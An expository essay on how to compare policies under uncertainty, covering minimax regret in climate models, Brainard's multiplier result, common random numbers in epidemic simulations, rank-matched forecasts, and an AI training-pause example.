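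Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and for some unknowns people can't agree on any. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, argue that climate modeling is such a case. Several dozen groups run climate models that project different amounts of warming from the same emissions, and nobody has a convincing way to weight them. Instead of averaging the models, Manski and colleagues propose the *minimax regret* rule. A planner finds the largest regret each policy could cause in any state of the world, then chooses the policy for which it is smallest.

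The rule is easy to apply with two options. Suppose the water authority knows only that the upgrade removes between 5 and 14 tonnes, so D lies between −3 and 6. Its regret could be as high as 3 tonnes if it upgrades and 6 tonnes if it doesn't, so it upgrades.

Manski and colleagues applied the rule to six climate models, which predict between 1.57 and 2.44°C of warming for every trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. For each climate model, they used a simple economic model, which adds the cost of cutting emissions to the damage from warming, to find the emissions path with the lowest total cost. They then calculated how much each path would cost if one of the other climate models were right. A path's regret is that cost minus the lowest possible cost under the model that is right. The lowest possible cost is 0.29 under GFDL, the model with the least warming, and 0.55 under MIROC, the model with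 the most.

| Path that is best for | Warming (°C per thousand billion tonnes) | Regret if GFDL is right | Regret if MIROC is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL | 1.57 | 0 | 0.066 |
| BCC | 1.86 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| FIO | 1.94 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| Hadley | 2.29 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| IPSL | 2.36 | 0.041 | 0.0004 |
| MIROC | 2.44 | 0.049 | 0 |

For each path, the larger of its two regrets is also the largest across all six models. The path designed for FIO has the smallest maximum, 0.021, so it is the minimax regret choice among these six. (The paper reports 0.017, because it takes the largest regret for each climate model that might be right, where its own definition calls for the largest regret for each policy.)

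A more pessimistic planner could use the *minimax* rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. That would be the path designed for MIROC, the model in which warming does the most damage. If GFDL turned out to be right, that path would have cost 0.049 more than necessary, a sixth of the lowest possible cost.

Minimax depends on outcome levels, while minimax regret depends on differences between policies. Suppose that if GFDL is right, the world will also suffer a depression that adds 1 to total cost whatever the climate policy. The worst case for every path is then the GFDL world, so the minimax planner switches to the path designed for GFDL. The regrets don't change, because the added cost is the same for every path and cancels.

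In their later paper *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad added uncertainty about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an economic model reduces the weight of future costs. Six climate models and seven rates from 1% to 7% make 42 possible states. They compared 43 policies, one designed for each state plus one with no emissions cuts. They did this under nine combinations of assumptions about costs and damages. Each time, the minimax regret policy was one designed for a 2% rate, and in seven of the nine cases it kept peak warming below 2°C even under the model with the most warming.

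A low rate does best because neglecting the future is a far bigger mistake if the right rate is low. In one illustration, the best level of emissions cuts would reduce the total cost of climate change from 0.79% to 0.51% of the present value of future world output if the right rate is 5%, and from 42% to 3.5% if it is 1%. A planner who wants to avoid the largest possible mistake therefore favours low rates, however unlikely they are. The result also depends on which rates the researchers allowed, since a range of 3% to 7% would have ruled out the 2% policy.

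*Positive tails and normative dogs*, a reply to Manski's case for minimax regret in medicine, makes the more general criticism that the minimax regret choice is the one with the highest expected utility at the midpoint of the range. In the upgrade example, D runs from −3 to 6 and the midpoint is 1.5, so the authority upgrades, just as it would if it thought every value in the range equally likely. The climate results fit this pattern, since FIO's warming is the closest of the six to the midpoint between GFDL and MIROC. A planner who uses the rule to avoid assigning probabilities is therefore still assigning them. If values near one end are less likely, the planner may choose the wrong policy and will tend to overvalue research.

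The criticism is strongest where people have some evidence about which values are more likely, as they usually do in medicine. But the case for minimax regret doesn't rest only on ignorance of which values are likely. DeCanio and colleagues suggest it as a compromise between people who disagree about the discount rate on ethical grounds, since it limits how far the chosen policy can fall short by any of their standards.

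### Brainard and the uncertain multiplier

So far the options have been fixed, and the question has been which to choose. Governments and central banks also have to decide how much of a policy to apply. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied how uncertainty about a policy's effect should change that decision. In the simplest version of his problem, the outcome is

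y = ax + u

where x is the policy setting, a is the effect of one unit of policy, and u is everything else that moves the outcome. For a central bank, y might be national output, x a cut in interest rates and u the state of the world economy. The bank has a target t, and its loss is the square of the miss, (y − t)². Here u is an additive shared error and a is a scale factor.

Suppose first that the bank knows a, and that u has an average of ū. The expected loss is

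E[(y − t)²] = (ax + ū − t)² + Var(u)

The bank can't change Var(u), so it minimises the loss by setting x = (t − ū)/a, which makes the first term zero. This setting is the same however uncertain u is. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, and the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* traces it to work by Theil in 1958.

Now suppose that the bank is unsure of a, which has an average of ā and is independent of u. The expected loss becomes

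E[(y − t)²] = (āx + ū − t)² + x² Var(a) + Var(u)

The new term grows with x, because a larger dose of an uncertain policy adds more uncertainty to the outcome. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

ā(āx + ū − t) + x Var(a) = 0

and so

x = (t − ū)/ā × 1 / (1 + Var(a)/ā²)

The first factor is what the bank would do if it were certain that a equals ā. The second is below 1 whenever a is uncertain, so the bank should do less and expect to fall short of its target. If output is heading for 2% below target and each unit of policy raises it by 1% ± 0.5%, the bank should apply 1.6 units instead of 2. If the effect is 1% ± 1%, it should apply only 1. A 15% uncertainty in the multiplier, like that in the load of the lake's treatment plant, would reduce the amount applied by only about 2%.

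This gave economists a possible reason why central banks change interest rates in small steps. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that older models had allowed only for additive uncertainty, which gives a bank no reason to move gradually.

Brainard's caution depends on a and u being independent. If they are correlated, the expected loss has a further term, 2x Cov(a, u), and the best setting becomes

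x = (ā(t − ū) − Cov(a, u)) / (ā² + Var(a))

If interest-rate cuts work best when the economy is weakest, their effect covaries negatively with the economy's strength, and the bank should cut more than it would if the two were independent. If the correlation is strong enough, the bank should cut more than it would under certainty.

Forecasts of u can still be valuable under certainty equivalence. If the bank knows a and learns u before it acts, it can hit the target exactly, which reduces the expected loss by Var(u). As in Claxton's argument, it can be worth paying to reduce uncertainty that doesn't affect today's choice.

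### When the level matters

The best setting in Brainard's problem depends on ū, the outcome the bank expects if it does nothing. Even a bank that knew the exact effect of its policy would have to forecast the economy's level to decide how much policy to apply. This is because the loss is squared, so closing one gap of 2% is worth more than closing two gaps of 1%. If the loss were linear, with higher output always better, the bank would need to know only the policy's effect and cost.

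The same holds for choices between two fixed options. An improvement of 10 tonnes is worth the same from any starting point if value is linear in the outcome, but the starting point matters if value has a bend or a step.

The World Meteorological Organization's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers* describes a farmer who spreads fertiliser only if the probability of rain is at least 80%, because without a little rain the fertiliser may go to waste. Fertiliser has no effect on the weather, so the difference in rainfall between spreading and waiting is zero, and any error in the rain forecast cancels out of that difference. But the farmer still needs the forecast, because the value of spreading depends on how likely it is to rain.

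Flood defences have a sharper threshold. Suppose a town sits behind a 5-metre dike, and a flood causes 100 million euros of damage in any year when the river's peak exceeds the dike. The town could build a reservoir upstream for the equivalent of 4 million euros a year. Engineers know it would lower the year's peak by exactly half a metre, whatever the peak would have been. The reservoir prevents a flood only if the peak would otherwise have been between 5 and 5.5 metres, so it is worth building if the yearly probability of such a peak is above 4%.

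| Forecast of the year's peak without the reservoir | Probability that the reservoir prevents a flood | Expected damage avoided per year | Worth 4 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 ± 0.5 m | 0.1% | 0.1 million | No |
| 3.5 ± 1.0 m | 4.4% | 4.4 million | Yes |
| 4.5 ± 0.5 m | 13.6% | 13.6 million | Yes |
| 6.5 ± 0.5 m | 2.1% | 2.1 million | No |

The reservoir lowers the peak by exactly half a metre in every row, but the right choice changes with the level. When the average peak is 3.5 metres, the dike is nearly always high enough, and when it is 6.5 metres, the river usually floods the town with or without the reservoir. The first two rows have the same average peak and differ only in forecast uncertainty, which comes from an additive error shared by both policies. That error cancels in the difference between the two peaks, but whether the town should build still depends on how large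 it is.

Choosing how much capacity to build also depends on the level. Suppose a hospital loses 1 unit for every bed that stands empty at the peak of an epidemic and 9 units for every patient without a bed. It should keep adding beds as long as the probability that the next one will be needed is above 10%. That means about 528 beds if it forecasts 400 ± 100 patients, but about 426 if it forecasts 400 ± 20. Comparing two capacities doesn't cancel the error in the patient forecast, because the number of patients determines what each extra bed is worth.

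Legal limits have a similar effect. Suppose a law requires the lake to receive less than 65 tonnes of phosphorus a year. The upgrade raises the chance of compliance from 37% to 63%. To be 95% sure of complying, the authority has to bring the average load down to about 40 tonnes, which means removing 20 tonnes more than the upgrade does. Most of this margin below the limit is needed because the river's load is uncertain by 15 tonnes. If better measurements cut this uncertainty to 5 tonnes, an average load of about 56 tonnes would be enough. Measuring the river did not help decide whether the upgrade was worth its cost, but here it saves the authority about 16 tonnes of clean-up.

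A fixed budget works like a legal limit on spending, so the choice depends on the total bill. A health service may know that a drug does more good per patient than its price of £5,000 would do elsewhere. But if between 1,000 and 3,000 patients will need the drug, the total bill is between £5 million and £15 million, and a service with £10 million to spend can't tell from the benefit per patient whether it can afford to treat everyone. K in the net benefit formula already reflects a limited budget, since it stands for what the service gives up elsewhere, but a single value of K works only for programmes small enough to displace little other care. A large programme would displace increasingly valuable care, so the right K would depend on the total bill.

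Wealth changes what a gain is worth in much the same way. An extra £2,000 a year matters more to a household with £10,000 than to one with £100,000. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, the gain is worth about nine times as much to the poorer household. The usual explanation of risk aversion is also that each extra pound is worth less than the last, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps.

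Two policies can have the same distribution of differences from the status quo, and it can still be right to adopt one and reject the other. Suppose a farming household earns £10,000 in dry years and £30,000 in wet years, which are equally likely. One scheme pays it £4,000 in dry years only, another pays £4,000 in wet years only, and each costs £2,000 every year. Either scheme raises or lowers the household's net income by £2,000 with equal probability, so the expected difference is zero. But with logarithmic utility, the household values its uncertain income without a scheme as much as a certain income of about £17,300. The dry-year scheme raises this figure to about £18,300, and the wet-year scheme lowers it to £16,000. The household should buy the dry-year scheme, which works as insurance, and refuse the other.

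An analyst who reports only the distribution of the difference leaves out whether the gains arrive when the household is poor. Here the separate distributions of income under each option contain that information, and the analyst can calculate expected utility from them, as noted in the objection about correlation.

For one family of risk-averse preferences, the choice between policies doesn't depend on the level. If utility is −exp(−cw), where w is wealth and c measures aversion to risk, then adding a fixed sum to wealth multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number, so the ranking stays the same. Adding an uncertain sum also leaves the ranking unchanged if that sum is independent of the policies' effects. Someone with these preferences would take the same gambles whether rich or poor. Most people don't behave this way, but it can be a good approximation for small gambles.

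When a policy has only a small effect, the curve relating outcomes to their value is usually close to a straight line over that range. A planner who knows the slope can then multiply it by the expected difference and ignore the curvature. But the slope still depends on the level. For example, if each degree of warming does more damage than the last, avoiding a tenth of a degree is worth more at 3 degrees of warming than at 1.5.

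## Simulating two policies so that their difference can be measured

The lake example has only three unknowns, so a few lines of algebra give the difference between the two policies. Many models are too complicated for algebra, so the modeller has to run the model under each policy and subtract one result from the other. If the model includes chance events, the difference depends on how the modeller handles chance in the two runs.

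The problem is worst in *agent-based models*, which simulate every person in a population and use random draws at each step to determine who meets whom, who falls ill and who dies. Suppose a model of an epidemic in a small town gives 300 infections on average, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The difference between two independent runs without any policy then has a standard deviation of 40 × 1.41, or about 57, so a single comparison can't reveal the effect of a policy that prevents 5 infections. To bring the standard error (the standard deviation of the averaged result) down to 1 infection, the modeller needs about 3,200 runs of each policy. If the runs came in pairs with a correlation of 0.99, the difference would have a standard deviation of only 5.7, and 32 pairs would be enough.

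*Common random numbers* can produce such pairs. The modeller gives each simulated event the same random draw under every policy. This is possible because a *random number generator* turns a starting value, the *seed*, into a long list of numbers that look random, and the same seed always gives the same list. Whenever the simulation reaches a chance event, it takes the next number on the list. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, a person with a 30% risk of infection catches the disease when their number is below 0.3.

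Running the model under both policies with the same seed is enough to match the random draws in simple systems, as Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) note in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. In an agent-based model this usually fails, because the draws stay matched only while both runs use the same number of random numbers.

### The placebo vaccine

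*Realizing Common Random Numbers*, by Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, uses the example of a vaccine that has no effect to explain the failure. The program draws one random number per vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine protects them, and it does so even when the probability of protection is zero.

Suppose three people each have a 30% risk of infection, and the list begins 0.62, 0.21, 0.45, 0.08. Without the vaccine, they use the first three numbers, and only the second person catches the disease. If the first person gets the placebo, the check uses up 0.62, so the three infections depend on 0.21, 0.45 and 0.08 instead. The first and third people now catch the disease and the second doesn't, so the placebo seems to have infected two people and protected one, even though it has no effect.

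In a longer simulation, the first extra draw also shifts the random numbers used for every later event, including how long each patient stays ill and whom they meet. After that draw, the two runs resemble each other little more than runs with different seeds, even though they share a seed.

A vaccine that works also reduces the number of random draws. In the paper's second example, the program draws an incubation time, the delay before symptoms, only for people who become infected. If the vaccine protects the first person, the program skips that draw and uses the number it would have supplied to determine whether the second person is infected. Whether one person falls ill therefore affects whether another does, even if they never meet. This link comes only from the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

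Mismatched random draws don't bias the average effect. The draws within each policy are still random, so with enough seeds the average outcome under each policy converges to the right value, and so does the difference between them. But the modeller needs more runs to estimate that difference precisely, and can't learn the policy's effect by comparing two individual runs or the same person's outcomes in both.

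Some modellers reduce the problem by keeping a separate list of random numbers for each kind of event, such as one for births and one for infections. An extra birth then doesn't shift the infection draws. But an extra infection draw still shifts every later infection draw, and it is hard to foresee every way a policy might change the order of events.

### Tying each draw to a named event

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* proposes calculating each number from the seed and the name of the event, such as "infection, person 2, day 14", instead of taking numbers from a list. The program uses a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that the results behave like random draws. The same seed and name always give the same number, so adding or skipping one event doesn't change the numbers used for the others.

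The placebo then becomes a useful test of the program. A run with the placebo should give exactly the same results as a run without it, and any discrepancy reveals a fault in the matching. (Identical results don't prove that the program has no such faults.)

The modeller still has to decide which events count as the same under two policies, and naming events too coarsely causes errors. For example, if the name of an infection event leaves out the day, each person keeps one random number for the whole simulation, so the same people are unlucky every day.

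The choice can also be a matter of judgement that software can't settle. Suppose an infectious nurse examines a patient at an appointment without the policy, and an equally infectious colleague does so under the policy. If the random number is assigned to the appointment, the patient gets the same draw with either nurse, and the policy makes no difference to them. If it is assigned to the pair of patient and nurse, a new nurse brings a new number, and the patient may catch the disease under one policy and not the other. The first choice treats nurses who are the same in the model as interchangeable, while the second allows for differences between them that the model leaves out.

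Some events occur in only one of the two runs. If a vaccine saves someone who later has children, those children need random draws that have no match in the other run. The children are a real consequence of the policy, so they belong in the difference.

Klein and his co-authors had already built a version of the method into Starsim, an open-source program for modelling diseases. Each kind of decision in Starsim has its own random number generator. At every time step, the program sets that generator to a position that depends only on the seed and the step. Each person has a numbered slot and takes the random number at that place in the draw, so the number doesn't depend on who else is in the population. Newborns are harder to match, because the second baby born in one run may be the third in the other. Starsim therefore uses a parent's random number to assign the baby's slot. To decide whether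 one person infects another, it combines the two people's random numbers into a new one.

Before Starsim, Kaminsky and colleagues (2019) produced matched epidemics, which they called perfect counterfactuals, for compartmental models. These models count how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered without following individuals. Klein and colleagues write that Kaminsky's methods don't apply to agent-based models. Earlier agent-based work with common random numbers, on breast cancer for example, had avoided the difficulty by using populations with no births and no contact between people.

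### Savings in three disease models

Klein and colleagues compared their method with the usual practice of using a single list of random numbers with the same seed under both policies, so the savings they report are in addition to whatever a shared seed achieves. They chose three models that differ in how far a change to one person's life can spread to others.

The first simulates 100,000 people in a population like that of sub-Saharan Africa from 2015 to 2030. People are born and die but don't infect each other. The policy is a package of treatments that prevents 60% of deaths from severe bleeding after childbirth. Without the package, one mother dies for every 1,000 live births, and half of the babies who lose their mothers die too. The package starts in 2020 at either 10% or 90% coverage, and each version runs 250 times.

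At the region's typical birth rates, a population of this size has three or four such deaths a year, so a package that reaches 10% of mothers prevents only about one death every five years. With a shared seed, the trend at 10% coverage was hard to see. Matched draws made the standard error of the difference in deaths 6.2 times smaller at 10% coverage and 1.75 times smaller at 90%. The number of runs needed for a given standard error falls by the square of these factors, which is about 38 at 10% coverage and 3 at 90%.

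The second model follows an infection through a fixed network of 10 to 10,000 people for six months, with a vaccine that cuts each recipient's susceptibility by 70%. The third simulates HIV from 1980 to 2070, starting with 10,000 people, and includes births, deaths and changing sexual relationships. One scenario ends a male circumcision programme in 2020 and the other continues it through 2025. Circumcision reduces men's risk of acquiring HIV by about 60%.

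| Model | Outcome | Policy or time horizon | Saving in runs from matched draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | Mothers' deaths | 10% coverage | 38-fold |
| Childbirth | Mothers' deaths | 90% coverage | 3-fold |
| Childbirth | Births | 10% coverage | 14,000-fold |
| Childbirth | Births | 90% coverage | 1,800-fold |
| Infection on a fixed network | Infections | 5% coverage | 10-fold to nearly 30-fold |
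| Infection on a fixed network | Infections | 90% coverage | about 20% |
| HIV | Infections averted | 5 years | 24-fold |
| HIV | Infections averted | 20 years | 2.3-fold |
| HIV | Infections averted | 50 years | 1.4-fold |
| HIV | Deaths averted | 5 years | 95-fold |
| HIV | Deaths averted | 20 years | 5.7-fold |
| HIV | Deaths averted | 50 years | 1.6-fold |

Matched draws save the most when the policy affects few people, because everyone else has the same history in both runs and cancels out of the difference. The package for mothers changes births only through the few women who survive because of it and then have another child, which explains the 14,000-fold saving. In the network model, the saving was largest in the population of ten people, where 5% coverage must often mean that nobody gets the vaccine and the two runs are identical.

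The benefit in the HIV simulations shrinks over time for the same reason. The reduction in the number of runs needed peaked at about 75-fold to 125-fold around three years after the scenarios diverged. Each infection that the programme prevents changes who infects whom later, and after fifty years the programme has affected most of the simulated people. Few events then happen the same way in both runs, so little of the random variation cancels when one run is subtracted from the other. Estimating the difference at fifty years therefore takes nearly as many runs as it would without this method.

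In the HIV model, many pairs of runs with a shared seed gave a negative number of infections averted, meaning that more people caught HIV when the programme continued than when it stopped. A health ministry might take this as a risk of the programme, but mismatched draws nearly always caused it. With matched draws, very few pairs gave a negative result, and those few are possible consequences of the model's rules. For example, a man who avoids infection at 20 might catch HIV at 30 and infect someone he would not otherwise have infected. In the childbirth model, which has no transmission between people, fewer mothers died with the package than without it in every matched pair.

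Extra runs make the average difference more precise, but if the draws are mismatched, the distribution of differences across pairs stays too wide however many pairs the modeller runs. Someone who wants to know how often a policy backfires therefore needs matched draws even with unlimited computing time.

Using this method may require programmers to rewrite an existing model, and anyone who changes the code later has to handle every random draw with care. One of Starsim's ways of matching partners also becomes very slow in large populations, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of people looking for a partner.

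### Ignorance that matching does not remove

Common random numbers remove only simulation noise. All the childbirth runs assumed that the package prevents 60% of deaths. Matched draws let us estimate the consequences of that assumption more precisely, but they give no information about whether the right figure is 60% or 40%.

Suppose that a programme prevents 200 infections on average, that uncertainty about its effectiveness gives this figure a standard deviation of 80, and that simulation noise adds a standard deviation of 60 in each pair of runs. The total standard deviation for a single pair is 100, because the variances add. If matching reduces the noise from 60 to 10, the total falls only to 81. Reducing it below 80 requires a better estimate of how well the programme works, because matching and extra computing reduce only the simulation noise.

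To include uncertainty about the model's parameters, the modeller draws new parameter values for each pair of runs and uses the same values for both policies. Henriksson and colleagues did this for the unknowns that their two kinds of fish farm shared.

Structural error also remains. If a model leaves out the possibility that circumcised men take more risks, every run has the same omission, and even perfectly matched draws will give a very precise but wrong estimate of the effect.

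### When only separate forecasts exist

Often the person who needs the difference didn't run the model and has only the published forecast for each policy. For example, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collects projections from many research teams for scenarios that differ in a decision, such as whether to vaccinate children. For each scenario, each team submits its forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths as 23 *quantiles*. One quantile, the 40th percentile of deaths, is the number that deaths stay below in 40% of the simulated futures. The quantiles don't show which results in two scenarios belong to the same future.

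In *Robust Scenario Interpretation from Multi-model Prediction Efforts*, Lu and Srivastava (2022) looked for a way to recover the difference without asking the teams for more work. Some teams would have to rewrite their simulations to produce a joint distribution. The files are also already large. Four scenarios for 50 states and 52 weeks take up more than 100 megabytes.

The method assumes that changing any unknown, or any combination of them, moves the outcome in the same direction under every scenario. For example, a more contagious variant causes more deaths whether or not children are vaccinated. If the assumption holds, possible futures rank from worst to best in the same order with and without vaccination. The analyst can then match outcomes by rank and subtract, say, the 40th percentile of one forecast from the 40th percentile of the other.

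With only 23 quantiles, most ranks fall between two published values. The algorithm deals with this as follows:

1. Draw a rank at random, such as 0.37.
2. Find the published quantiles on either side of it, for example the 35th and 40th percentiles, in both forecasts.
3. Calculate the smallest possible difference, which is the lower value from the first forecast minus the higher value from the second, and the largest possible difference, which is the higher value from the first minus the lower value from the second.
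4. Repeat this 100,000 times, and use the two resulting lists to find an interval that contains the difference with at least the required probability.

For the lake, the 35th and 40th percentiles are 64.1 and 66.1 tonnes without the upgrade and 54.2 and 56.2 tonnes with it. At a rank of 0.37, the upgrade therefore removes between 7.9 and 11.9 tonnes.

Lu and Srivastava call their assumption strong and measure a model's departure from it as the largest gap between the ranks of two outcomes that belong to the same future. If a future is at the 50th percentile without vaccination and the 56th with it, its gap is 0.06. They estimate the largest gap from the weeks before the decision takes effect, when the two forecasts should be identical and any mismatch between their quantiles shows how far the ranks can differ. The algorithm then searches a wider band of ranks. With a gap of 0.05, a rank of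 0.37 would use the 30th and 45th percentiles instead of the 35th and 40th. The method also assumes that the mismatch is never larger after the decision than before it. Lu and Srivastava judge the violations in the hub's models to be small.

The lake is a good test of rank matching because its true joint distribution is known. The table gives the spread of the difference under four ways of pairing the two forecasts, and the chance that the upgrade removes less than the 8 tonnes needed to justify its cost. The average difference is 10 tonnes in every case.

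| How the forecasts are paired | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of removing less than 8 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Same rank | 0.2 tonnes | almost 0% |
| True pairing | 1.8 tonnes | 13% |
| Independent | 21.5 tonnes | 46% |
| Opposite rank | 30.4 tonnes | 47% |

Rank matching understates the uncertainty by a factor of about ten. It gets the direction of the upgrade's effect right, but it would lead the authority to believe that a good but uncertain investment is a sure one.

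It fails because the unknowns can change together. Suppose the river brings 51 tonnes instead of 50 and the upgrade removes 60% of the plant's load instead of 50%. The total rises from 70 to 71 tonnes without the upgrade, and falls from 60 to 59 with it. This future is worse than average under one policy and better than average under the other, so its rank differs between the two. Lu and Srivastava concede that their assumption is more likely to hold for one unknown at a time than for several together.

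Their measure of violation would not detect the problem in the lake. Before the upgrade, the fraction it will remove has no effect on the phosphorus, so the two forecasts are identical and the estimated mismatch is zero. Afterwards, the ranks of the two outcomes differ by about 5 percentile points in a typical future. Near the middle of the forecast, 5 points correspond to 1.9 tonnes, about as much as the whole uncertainty in the upgrade's effect. The effectiveness of a vaccine is the same sort of unknown, because it can't affect any forecast until vaccination starts. Data from the weeks before the decision therefore can't reveal such option-specific errors.

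The published quantiles can hide this weakness. If a team published the lake forecasts as 23 quantiles, mostly 5 points apart, the algorithm would give a 90% interval of roughly 4 to 16 tonnes. The true interval is 7 to 13, so the result would look cautious, but the extra width comes only from the gaps between the quantiles. Publishing a more detailed forecast, with hundreds of quantiles, would make the answer worse by shrinking the interval to well under 1 tonne wide.

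### Bounds without a joint distribution

A team that runs a model can calculate the joint distribution of the model's outcomes under the two policies. Nobody can do this for the real world, because a country carries out only one of the policies. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* notes that statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Randomised trials can't show how many people a policy helps and how many it harms. Suppose that in a very large trial 10% of the people without a vaccine fall ill and 6% of the people with it do. The vaccine may have protected 4% of people and harmed nobody, or it may have protected all of the 10% who would have fallen ill and caused illness in another 6% who would have stayed healthy. Each participant is in only one group, so both explanations fit the results, and a larger trial would not distinguish them. We can conclude only that the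 vaccine protects between 4% and 10% of people and harms between 0% and 6%.

Student's ten patients each took both drugs, but on different nights. The pairing therefore gives the joint distribution of outcomes under the two drugs only if each patient started the second trial in the same condition as the first. That is a reasonable assumption for sleep, but nobody can return a whole country to the start of an epidemic to try the other policy.

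A simulation with matched draws avoids the problem by making an assumption. The program draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each person and uses it both with and without the vaccine. If the risk of infection is 10% without the vaccine and 6% with it, a person whose number is below 0.06 falls ill either way, a person whose number is between 0.06 and 0.10 falls ill only without the vaccine, and everyone else stays healthy. The modeller is therefore assuming that the vaccine never makes anyone ill who would otherwise have stayed healthy. That is sensible for most vaccines, but it is based on the modeller's knowledge of vaccines, and the trial can't confirm it.

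Without such an assumption, the separate distributions still limit how much the difference can vary. Because a correlation lies between −1 and +1, the standard deviation of the difference is at least the gap between the two standard deviations and at most their sum. Rank matching produces the lower limit for the lake because it pairs the outcomes so that the difference varies least. It is therefore the most optimistic pairing compatible with the two forecasts, and an analyst who uses it should have a positive reason to believe it.

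The forecasts also limit the probability that a policy helps. Pick any threshold, such as 65 tonnes of phosphorus. If the load in some future would be above 65 tonnes without the upgrade and is below 65 with it, the upgrade must have helped in that future. Such futures make up at least

P(load with the upgrade is below 65) − P(load without the upgrade is below 65)

of the total. This is true of every threshold, so the analyst can use whichever gives the largest number. For the lake that is 65 tonnes, and the bound is 63% − 37% = 26%. Statisticians call the tightest limits of this kind *Makarov bounds*.

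So the two published forecasts guarantee only that the upgrade helps in at least 26% of futures. They would also fit an upgrade that does nothing in the other 74% and removes an average of 39 tonnes where it works. Someone who saw only the two totals could not rule this out, although it is absurd for a treatment plant that emits only 20 tonnes on average. Knowing that the upgrade removes phosphorus from the plant's discharge and adds none raises the guaranteed share from 26% to 100%.

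### A training delay and an uncertain date

The outcome can also be a date. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the large first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay, from November to January, was mainly to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). In a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

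Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days in the model of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement is much shorter than six weeks because the company's other research continues during the pause.

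To estimate how long a pause would delay a given AI capability, a modeller simulates AI progress with and without the pause and counts the days between the dates on which the two simulations reach that capability. The modeller repeats this for every simulated future and takes the median. Anything that makes dangerous capabilities arrive early or late in a given future, such as how much AI speeds up research, moves both dates.

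The date itself is far less certain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods to forecast when AI will fully automate AI research. Their central estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028, a spread of about 16 months. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of full automation of AI research before 2029, and now they all think it will probably happen in 2027.

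A delay of 2 to 3 days is about half a percent of that 16-month range. Suppose the date had a standard deviation of 200 days across simulated futures. If the modeller simulated the two policies in independent futures, they would need about 80,000 runs of each to reduce the standard error of the average delay to one day.

Most of the uncertainty about the date cancels, but some also affects the delay. Lifland also estimates the effect of a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. If every improved model had to wait 60 to 90 days from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Lifland describes both as medians of wide distributions. The delay probably scales with how much AI speeds up research, since that determines how much progress a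 company loses by working with an older model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, with a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence. An unexpected speed-up in AI progress gives some reason to doubt the model's structure. In November an independent evaluator, METR, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which the most aggressive version of their forecast had given less than a 4% chance. If the model omits whatever caused the surprise, that factor may affect the two trajectories differently, and the true delay could be well outside 2 to 3 days for each day of waiting.

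## How much warming an emissions policy avoids

When a country cuts its carbon dioxide emissions, less of the gas builds up in the atmosphere and the planet warms less. How much less depends on physics. As in the lake example, some of the unknowns cancel when one policy's warming is subtracted from the other's, and others multiply the difference.

### Reference periods

Because climate models disagree about the planet's absolute temperature, modellers report *anomalies*, which are temperatures minus the same model's average over a reference period. Subtracting that average removes a model's constant error, but the error can still affect results that depend on absolute temperature, such as how much ice melts.

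Every model's anomaly averages zero over the reference period, so the models match there by construction, and their forecasts tend to differ more for years further from that period. Suppose one model has warmed by 1.0 degree since 1850–1900 and will warm by another 0.8 by 2050, and a more sensitive model has warmed by 1.5 and will warm by another 1.2. Their forecasts for 2050 are 0.9 degrees apart when measured from 1850–1900 but only 0.4 apart when measured from today.

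Measured temperatures show the same effect. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) estimates that 2011–2020 was 1.09°C warmer than 1850–1900, with a range of 0.95 to 1.20°C. It estimates the warming from 2003–2012 to 2011–2020 at 0.19°C, with a range of 0.16 to 0.22°C, about a quarter as wide.

The reference period also changes which sources of uncertainty seem to matter. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined 10,000 possible emissions paths with 1,001 versions of a simple climate model and measured warming from preindustrial times. Uncertainty about how the climate responds was a substantial share of the total even in the first year of the forecast. *Certainties and Uncertainties* (Sarofim, 2026) measured warming from 2020 instead. Natural variability,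 the fluctuations such as El Niño that happen without outside influence, then accounted for nearly all the uncertainty in the first year and more than half of it for about 14 years.

To express the results as warming since preindustrial times, Sarofim added the measured warming of 1.25°C for 2015–2024 to every run. This sensibly replaces each model version's estimate of past warming with a measurement, but it doesn't correct the model's response to later emissions. The middle run had warmed about 0.21°C less than the real world by 2015–2024, and a model that has responded too weakly so far may continue to do so.

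The difference in warming between two policies doesn't depend on the reference period. Both runs of a model have the same past, so subtracting the reference-period average from each leaves the gap between them unchanged. The period matters only for absolute levels of warming, such as the Paris Agreement's limits of 1.5 and 2°C above preindustrial temperatures.

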